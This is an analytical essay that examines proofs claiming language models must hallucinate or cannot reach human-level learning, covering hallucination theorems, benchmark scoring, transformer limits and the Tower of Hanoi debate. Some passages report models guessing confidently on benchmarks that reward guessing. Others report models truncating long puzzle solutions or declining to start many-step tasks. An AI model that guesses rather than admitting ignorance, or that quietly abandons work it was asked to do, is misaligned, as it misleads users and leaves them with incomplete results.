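The proof uses only one property of language models, that they are computable, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator. If we define the correct answer, f, as the calculator's answer plus one, the calculator is always wrong. The proof also applies to a person whose answers are computable. If Maria says that Paris is the capital of France, we can define f to give a different answer, which makes hers a hallucination. If her answers are not computable, some f still disagrees with them, although f may not be computable either.

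Xu and colleagues base this on a theorem from learning theory that no single procedure can learn every computable function from examples. Suppose a teacher writes down a sequence of numbers and asks a student to predict each one before he writes it. If he always writes a number other than the one she predicted, she will never be right, however many examples she has seen. If her predictions are computable, the sequence also follows a computable rule, so it is one of the functions the theorem covers. But her failure to predict it doesn't show that she can't learn arithmetic.

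Xu and colleagues also identify tasks that take too long for present models. Listing every string of n letters made from a and b, for example, takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial in n. People have the same trouble, since someone who wrote one string a second would need 34 years to finish the list for n = 30.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as databases, programmed restrictions or human control. This may be good advice, but the diagonal proof does not support it, since the proof would equally disqualify an unaided human. The paper also says that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. That is true in the ordinary sense of "hallucinate" but not under the paper's own definition.

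### Infinitely many mistakes that almost never happen

Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and in general question i with probability 2⁻ⁱ. A model answers the first thirty questions correctly and gets every later question wrong. It makes mistakes on infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is

2⁻³¹ + 2⁻³² + 2⁻³³ + … = 2⁻³⁰,

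which is about one in a billion. If the model answered a million questions a day, it would make a mistake about once every three years.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can in principle be made as small as you like, whatever the truth is. They also strengthened the diagonal result by constructing a single truth on which every language model fails infinitely often. That truth is uncomputable, since otherwise some model would match it.

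"Good" data here means that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and that every training answer is acceptable. Some amount of good data is enough in any case, but nobody can say in advance how much without knowing something about the length of the questions, for instance that at least 99.9 per cent of them have fewer than 500 characters.

Suzuki and colleagues use a very simple learner in their proof, the *Rote Memorizer*, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. Given enough data, it will have seen nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask. The amount needed can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the length of the text. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues proved that no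 learner can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the questions or the truth. They don't think that real models need so much data, because real language has patterns.

The theorem refutes the idea that the diagonal argument sets a minimum hallucination rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, claims that fundamental limits and flawed data together "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate". Flawed data might, but the diagonal argument is compatible with any rate above zero, however small. The theorem is not evidence that any existing model rarely hallucinates, but Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

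*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) draws a milder conclusion, that if Xu and colleagues are right, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That policy is sensible for any source that is sometimes wrong, including a newspaper, and doesn't depend on a theorem about computability.

### Facts that appear only once

Statistical arguments start from how developers train language models, so we can use them to draw conclusions about how often the models go wrong. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, a *base model* learns to imitate a huge collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result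 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Counting the facts that appear only once in the text gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from it, by a method that Turing devised and Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird will be of a species she hasn't seen is then about 5 per cent. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about a fifth of further examples would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model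 that imitates the text will still give dates for these people, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The general proof compares producing statements with sorting them into valid and false. V is the number of valid statements the model might produce, and E is the number of plausible false ones. The model can be used as a sorter by accepting as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E.

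- Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the false statements. There are aE of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least a.
- Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up a fraction b of genuine text. If the model is calibrated, it also gives rejected statements a total probability of b. At most V/E of this can belong to valid statements, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest belongs to false ones.
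- So the model produces false statements at a rate of at least a + b − V/E.

If nothing in the training text helps distinguish true birthdays from false ones, sorting them is no better than tossing a coin, and a + b is about 1. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, V/E is tiny, so nearly every such birthday the model produces is false.

In this proof, a model is "calibrated" if it gives the accepted statements the same total probability as they have in genuine text. The bound weakens by the size of any mismatch. Pretraining tends to remove the mismatch, because if the accepted statements had too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's training score.

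The theorem for arbitrary facts includes some further corrections and holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With a hundred million training examples about birthdays, the corrections lower the bound by about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18 per cent wrong rather than 20. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is barely above this bound, so the bound could not be much higher.

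A system can escape the bound by not being calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues suggest combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator. The system answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and they conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". By Xu and colleagues' definition, the same system would hallucinate on nearly every question, because "I don't know" rarely matches f.

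The substitution test gives a mixed result here. People also can't know the birthday of someone they have never heard of, but they can say so, and they don't have to state birthdays as often as obituaries do. A writer who had to produce a hundred realistic obituaries of obscure people without looking anything up would have to invent dates, and a base model is in much the same position. Chatbots differ because developers train them further after pretraining and can teach them to abstain.

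This is compatible with the result of Suzuki and colleagues. Their learner needs enough data to have already seen nearly every question users will ask, so hardly any of the facts users ask about would be missing from the data. But many facts appear in real training text only once or not at all.

### Exams that reward guessing

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, had evidently not taught it to abstain.

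Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a student taking an exam of 100 four-choice questions knows 70 of the answers and has no idea about the other 30. If she leaves those blank, she scores 70. If she guesses, she can expect to score 77.5, but she will also give 22 or 23 wrong answers. When blanks and wrong answers both earn nothing, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way, so a developer who trains a model to do well on them is training it to guess.

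Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability that an answer is right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The student who guesses on 30 questions can then expect 55 points instead of 77.5, so she does better to leave them blank. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

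The mathematics is the same for students as for models, and Kalai and colleagues draw the comparison themselves. Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues think that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while language models are always in "test-taking" mode. If so, the cause is a choice that developers and test-writers made and can change. The argument establishes that most tests reward guessing, but not what share of hallucinations this explains.

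Some mistakes have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. The company's reasoning model R1, which works through a problem before answering, correctly counted one by spelling the word out. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but if the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

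### An auction inside the model

A more unusual argument comes from economics. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, pictures a model's answer as the outcome of an auction. The bidders are parts of the model that each hold some knowledge, and the auction credits or charges them for their influence on the answer. He would like four things:

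- *Truthfulness:* each part does best by reporting what it knows, whatever the others report.
- *Conservation:* the credits and charges add up to zero.
- *Participation:* no part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- *Optimality:* the answer is the best one that the reported knowledge supports.

He proves that these cannot all hold when the parts *contest* a relevant fact, which roughly means that all of them hold it.

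To see why, suppose two parts hold the same fact, and the answer is worth 1 if at least one reports it and 0 otherwise. By a known theorem in economics, truthfulness and optimality determine all the credits and charges except for one adjustment to each part, which can depend only on the other part's report. The account balances only if the two adjustments add up to the value of the answer in all four cases: both parts report the fact, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does.

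The adjustments for "both" and "neither" must have the same total as those for the two cases in which only one part reports, because each adjustment takes each of its two values once in either pair. But the values of the answer total 1 + 0 = 1 in the first pair and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second, so the adjustments cannot balance them in all four cases. If the parts held different facts worth 1 each, the totals would be 2 + 0 and 1 + 1, which are equal, and the adjustments could balance them.

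Economists developed this theory for people, so the argument still applies when people are substituted for language models. Suppose that three doctors all know that a drug is dangerous for a patient. No scheme of payments for their advice can have all four properties, but they can still tell the patient not to take the drug, because the theorem restricts the payments and not the truth of the answer. Karpowicz writes that the theorem does not prove that the output must be incorrect. He adds that the obstacle disappears if a single available answer can express all the relevant truth, or if honesty only has to be the best policy on average.

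Karpowicz also has a version for probabilities, which works equally well for weather forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, another gives 10 per cent, and it rains. A common penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The two forecasters' penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the penalty for their pooled forecast of 50 per cent is 0.69. Karpowicz reads the gap as a sign of excess confidence created by pooling, which is a strange description of this case because 50 per cent is less confident than either forecast.

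In a third version, about the *transformer*, the design behind most language models, there is always a gap. But dividing the model into parts differently changes the size of the gap without changing the output. Karpowicz therefore calls the gap a diagnostic of the accounting rather than a judgment of the answer.

Karpowicz's opening example suggests that the theorem has little to do with falsehood. A user asks how some diplomatic talks ended, and the model has information about the talks but not the outcome. It could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz counts this reply as truthful and says it uses the available knowledge. He faults it because the user may find it unsatisfying, but a user may also find a diplomat's honest answer unsatisfying.

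### Measured hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 4 per cent therefore means that 4 per cent of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers, not that 4 per cent of all the model's answers were wrong.

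Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79 per cent of the questions correctly. It also has the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, or about 57 per cent of those it did not get right. So although Fable 5.2 recalls the most facts of any model on the list, it is far more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

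A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. It almost always declined to answer rather than give a wrong answer.

The diagonal theorem cannot explain any of these figures. It applies equally to every model in the ranking, so it can't account for the difference between 4 per cent and 57 per cent. It would also apply to a model that scored zero. For any finite list of questions, including this benchmark, there is a program that stores the right answers. Nobody defined the answer to any of the benchmark's questions by looking at a model's output and choosing something else.

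The statistical arguments explain the results better. Rare facts may explain why even the best model cannot answer a fifth of the questions, and differences in how readily models abstain can explain why their hallucination rates vary so much. The net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for a confidence target of 50 per cent. A developer who wants a high net score should train the model to decline whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

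## Proofs that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The proofs about hallucination concern mistakes that trained models make. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concluded more broadly that no feasible amount of training on human data will produce a human-like mind. They grant that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a program that behaves like a person may exist and may even run quickly. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time.

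### Hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For an *intractable* problem, the number of steps grows much faster, often like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. An intractable problem may be computable, unlike the halting problem, but computing the answer can take too long to be useful.

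The usual way to show that a problem is intractable is a *reduction*. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, explain it with a parent who has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments while her child colours maps with three crayons, without giving neighbouring areas the same colour. Suppose the parent finds an easy way to turn any scheduling task into a map, and to turn the coloured map back into a schedule. If map colouring were always easy, scheduling would be easy too. But scheduling is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nearly all computer scientists believe there is no such method. So map colouring must also be hard, even though it looks easy.

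### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues named their theorem after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each of her examples pairs a situation, represented as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it.

Her problem, *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program of length at most K that picks human-like behaviours slightly more often than chance. For example, if two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time, and her program has to do slightly better. The required margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. She also needs only a similarly small probability of success.

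The theorem relies on another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies examples that each consist of a string of n digits and a label, 0 or 1, and promises that one of these is true:

- Some short, fast program predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program that short predicts the label noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, because the two cases are so different, but it follows from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that the problem is intractable. The reduction then goes as follows:

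1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin toss, a good short program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no good short program, because M would have found one.
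5. So M gives a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is no fast solution, there is no such M.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception as well as to whole minds. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable. They are mainly arguing against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and will arrive soon.

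AI-by-Learning is a test of how closely a program resembles people, not how capable it is. A program that instantly multiplied two twenty-digit numbers would not be behaving like a person, who would need to work out the answer on paper. So even if the proof worked, AI might still do most human jobs as well as people do, but in a different way.

### The same proof for photographs

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof would also rule out learning tasks that machines have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and by 2012 a neural network had learned to classify them well. If you replace the situations in the proof with photographs and the human-like behaviours with correct labels, the mathematics stays the same, because nothing in it depends on the examples coming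 from people. The proof would therefore imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable.

Guerzhoy adds a simpler task, learning to tell pictures whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The proof would rule this out too, although it is certainly learnable. Guerzhoy includes this example because one could insist that the earlier task really is intractable and that engineers somehow managed it anyway.

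He traces the error to the second step of the reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as samples of human behaviour, but the examples M receives in that step come from Perfect-vs-Chance and may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns very well from human behaviour might fail on these examples without any contradiction. The logic works if M must learn from any source of examples that a program can sample quickly, but then the theorem establishes only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

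The Ingenia theorem is a worst-case result, but van Rooij and colleagues need the much stronger claim that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Map colouring is also hard in the worst case, yet a child can colour the states of Australia with three crayons in a few minutes. Human behaviour has many regularities that a learner can use. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people mostly answer questions in sentences.

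Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers must face a problem at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because her conditions are so favourable. Guerzhoy answers that giving her perfect data makes her problem easier, but requiring her method to work on arbitrary data may make it harder. The difficulty of her problem therefore doesn't show how hard it is to learn from people.

The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar objection using the example of phone autocorrect, which works much better than chance although it cannot check every string a user might mean. Gyges calls the Ingenia argument a counting argument because van Rooij and colleagues illustrate it with the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. That description fits the illustration, but the proof itself is a reduction and doesn't depend on the number of situations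 alone.

The illustration is a strange choice today, since chatbots routinely hold fifteen-minute conversations. Their replies are not always good, but they clearly beat chance, because a random string of letters would almost never be a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI will still be wrong in "exponentially many situations". This could be true of a system that is hardly ever wrong, just as a model can fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks.

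### What a better proof would need

Guerzhoy discusses three obstacles to repairing the proof. First, proving anything about how hard human behaviour is to learn requires a mathematical definition of that behaviour. It isn't enough to say that people do so many different things that their behaviour is almost arbitrary. Mathematicians know of sources that no fast method can learn, such as those built from cryptographic functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, but nobody has shown that such sources arise naturally in what people do.

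A defender might instead look for some unlearnable part of human behaviour. People can follow many procedures with pencil and paper, including encryption. Suppose a clerk enciphers messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random digits that she uses only once. No AI could learn to predict the result without seeing the pad, but the clerk's colleagues couldn't either, and their failure wouldn't show that they lack intelligence. Guerzhoy himself argues that the unlearnable part would have to be interesting. He adds that many procedures become easier to learn if the data include people's intermediate steps, or a program for the procedure.

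The remaining obstacle is *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The network that learned ImageNet was designed in a way that suited photographs. For example, it looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which helps because a cat can appear anywhere in it. A search with no such preferences might never have succeeded. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right biases for human-level AI, but as far as he knows, nobody has proved that they can't.

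He doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI can be learned from data, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that it is inevitable. They do not seem to have published a reply.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show precisely why every learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose a bakery may be open or shut on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which gives eight possible patterns. Ann and Bob see what happens on Monday and Tuesday and have to predict Wednesday. Ann always predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and Bob always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight patterns. Any other way of predicting would do equally well, because for each combination of Monday and Tuesday there is one pattern in which the bakery opens on Wednesday and one in which it doesn't.

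The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, if you average over every possible pattern and give each the same weight. The calculation is the same whether the learner is a person or a computer program. People sometimes take the theorems to mean that general-purpose AI is impossible, but if the theorems ruled out successful learning by machines, they would also rule it out for brains.

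They rule out neither, because real-world patterns don't occur at random. A bakery that opened on Monday and Tuesday will probably open on Wednesday, so in real life Ann does better than Bob. As Gyges puts it, the problems people want to solve have structure, and a technique that works on one often works on others.

Some people accept the consequence that humans are not generally intelligent either. The AI researcher François Chollet took this position in 2017, and Yann LeCun defended it in an exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. Others reply that an intelligence can be general without being able to solve every possible problem.

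A universal learner would have to learn every possible pattern, and nothing finite can do that. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures made of 100 black or white squares, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ ways to sort them into two groups. A brain or computer with 10¹⁵ bits of memory can be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of these ways. But almost all of them are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn.

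People are general in a more modest sense. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of someone who plays chess, works out why their opponent has angrily left the room, and later uses the incident in a novel. People did not evolve specifically to play chess or write novels. In principle, people with pencil and paper can also follow any program they are given. Computers can do this too, and it is much easier than discovering every rule from examples.

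Chollet and LeCun's position is consistent, and it only requires them to stop calling people "general", which is easier to accept than denying that a schoolteacher understands multiplication. But their position doesn't show that machines can't equal people. A machine could have the same range of abilities as a person, or perhaps a wider one, without being universal. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that some writers confuse the constraints on evolved brains with constraints on intelligence in general. Unlike a data centre, for instance, a brain has to run on the food its owner can find.

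### Evolution and childhood

People have biases suited to learning to be human, and they acquired those biases somehow. Many people therefore regard evolution as an existence proof that human-level intelligence can be produced, since nature produced it. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the outer process of natural selection, which gradually changed the design of the brain, from the inner process the brain runs, which turns what a person sees and hears into actions. Much of childhood learning belongs to the inner process.

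A child's learning resembles Dr. Ingenia's problem much more closely than evolution does. A baby adopted by a family in Osaka will learn Japanese and Japanese manners from a limited sample of what the people around her do. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that the brain is a computer. If no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples, then children can't do it either, but they routinely do.

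The obvious explanation is that the child's brain is like the brains of the people she is learning from, so she is inclined to guess the right patterns. An engineer can't simply give a machine a baby's brain, and this may be a serious practical difficulty. But anyone who raises it as an objection concedes Guerzhoy's point that whether learning is feasible depends on the learner's biases.

Evolution is a weaker counterexample because any creature that survived and reproduced would do, and it didn't have to match a sample of human behaviour. Similarly, shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, but is very unlikely to produce a particular one. Evolution also had billions of years. Its success shows that a physical process can produce human minds, but not that a company can do it soon by training on data.

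Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, looked at evolution directly in a 2020 paper. They considered three theories in which evolution gave people quick ways of making decisions, such as a collection of simple rules of thumb. They proved that finding a suitable mind of any of these kinds for an arbitrary environment is itself intractable. The randomness of mutation doesn't help, because random searches face the same limits. Evolution could easily produce a mind that compares every possible action in every possible situation, since a short program can do that, but such a mind would take far too long to decide anything.

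Rich and colleagues still accepted that people evolved. They suggested that the world must be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution, meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks, but they acknowledged that this is not yet an explanation.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, considers the objection that evolution got lucky. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, it might be a fair coin, but it is more sensible to examine how it was made. Similarly, one should look for features of the environment that made evolution likely to succeed. The paper also considers the objection that the hard cases may never arise in practice. It accepts that such cases may explain the result, and recommends looking for constraints that exclude them and make the problem tractable.

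This good advice also applies to Dr. Ingenia's problem. If the world is constrained enough for evolution and children's learning to be tractable, human behaviour may also be constrained enough for machine learning. These researchers look for a missing constraint when a proof shows that evolving certain minds is intractable, but van Rooij and colleagues conclude from a similar proof about learning human-like AI that it can't be done.

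They could fairly answer that nobody has identified the constraints that would make it feasible, so nobody can guarantee that machine learning will succeed. That would rebut someone who says human-level AI is inevitable. But van Rooij has continued to make the stronger claim, which a theorem about arbitrary data does not support. In 2026 she and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists about the misuse of AI in their research. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", and that even with astronomical resources companies won't get close.

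## Finite memory, fixed computation and accumulating errors

A language model has finite memory and does a limited amount of work for each word it produces, however well developers train it. Some critics argue that these limits alone put many ordinary tasks beyond it. Others argue that the small chance of a mistake at each step builds up over a long piece of work.

### Working things out before writing

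A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. The amount of computation depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token input, whether a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

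Some tasks need many steps that depend on one another. Suppose five cups stand in a row and you have a list of instructions for rearranging them. You could find out where the cups end up by following the instructions one by one. With helpers, you could do it faster by merging neighbouring instructions into single rearrangements, then merging the results, and so on. But 128 instructions would still take seven rounds of merging, and doubling the list adds another round. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is, so it should fail on a long enough list if it has to answer immediately.

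Merrill and Sabharwal describe the theorems behind this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Tracking the cups is almost certainly outside this class, as is finding out whether a driver can get from one town to another through one-way streets, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every tractable problem.

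A model can get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so the layers can carry on from where they stopped. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly modified transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. If the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the tractable problems. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with no limit on the chain's length, transformers close to those in actual use can simulate any Turing machine.

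These theorems establish only that suitable transformers exist, and training might not produce them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore trained small transformers on a puzzle like the one with the cups, using lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements from a set of 60. The models that wrote a chain solved lists of every length. Erasing the chain before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance, or one in 60. In larger, publicly available models tested on school mathematics competitions and similar problems, erasing the chain cut accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, while shuffling its sentences didn't lower accuracy.

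People depend on writing too. Turing's clerk, who could take in only a few symbols at a glance, needed paper to do a long calculation. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and later estimates are nearer four. Most adults can't multiply 4,729 by 386 in their heads, although they could do it on paper when they were ten, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand multiplication.

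A person can take many steps silently before answering, whereas a standard transformer can take only as many as its layers allow before it must produce a token. But a transformer can use hundreds of thousands of earlier tokens, while a person may forget a telephone number before writing it down. Both can do long calculations if they can write down intermediate results.

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of work. They estimate that a model performs N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They claim that the model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the input describes a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N. They apply this to multiplying matrices, to listing every string of a given length, and to AI agents that check each other's work. For example, they calculate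 that checking whether a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest would require comparing about 10¹⁷ routes.

But Sikka and Sikka's estimate is for a single token. A model that writes a thousand tokens does that work a thousand times. People can also do only a limited amount of thinking in a second, but they can still do tasks that take an hour. Even for a single token, the claim is wrong about many tasks of n³ steps, because n³ is less than N² × d whenever n is less than both N and d, and d is usually in the thousands. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model got it right by accident.

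Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain before answering, escape the limit. They argue that a single step of the reasoning may be too hard. But a model can break that step into smaller ones, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this down to single steps of a Turing machine. They also argue, correctly, that some tasks would need more tokens than is practical to generate. People don't have enough time for those tasks either. Comparing 10¹⁷ routes at one a second would take about three billion years. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, but running one model several times provides the same extra computation.

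However, a method from the 1960s finds the shortest route through 20 cities without comparing every route. It takes about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model with access to a computer can write a program for this method in a few hundred tokens and run it, and the estimate of N² × d doesn't count the program's computation.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment by researchers at Apple, which many people took as evidence that AI models don't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

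- *Tower of Hanoi:* move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five discs and 255 for eight.
- *Checker Jumping:* make red and blue counters on a single row change places.
- *River Crossing:* take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
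- *Blocks World:* rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without reasoning first, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning helped on medium ones, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18 per cent of its attempts with eight discs and almost none with nine. Models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the instructions made almost no difference.

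Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen objected that long lists of moves may not fit in a model's output. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disc solution. The limit can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the whole list takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit. He suggested that they were cutting their answers short, since one had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". According to Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, the engineer Sean Goedecke saw something similar in his own tests, where models often declined even to start on hundreds of steps.

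This may be why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles, but it does not explain their wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disc puzzle the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves needed.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. They have since dropped those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. But most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Lawsen's comment had begun as a joke and contained mathematical errors.

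Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that allowing programs defeats the purpose of the test, just as allowing software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a model can follow a procedure unaided. But writing a correct program is also evidence that a model understands the puzzle, unless it memorised the program, which is possible because many such programs are online.

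Others replied that people fail too. Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple results, accepted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that many people go wrong with eight discs. If failing at eight discs showed that a model can't reason, it would show the same about those people. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the study, told Marcus that the argument rested instead on how the models failed, since what they wrote did not look like a logical process even when they were given the method.

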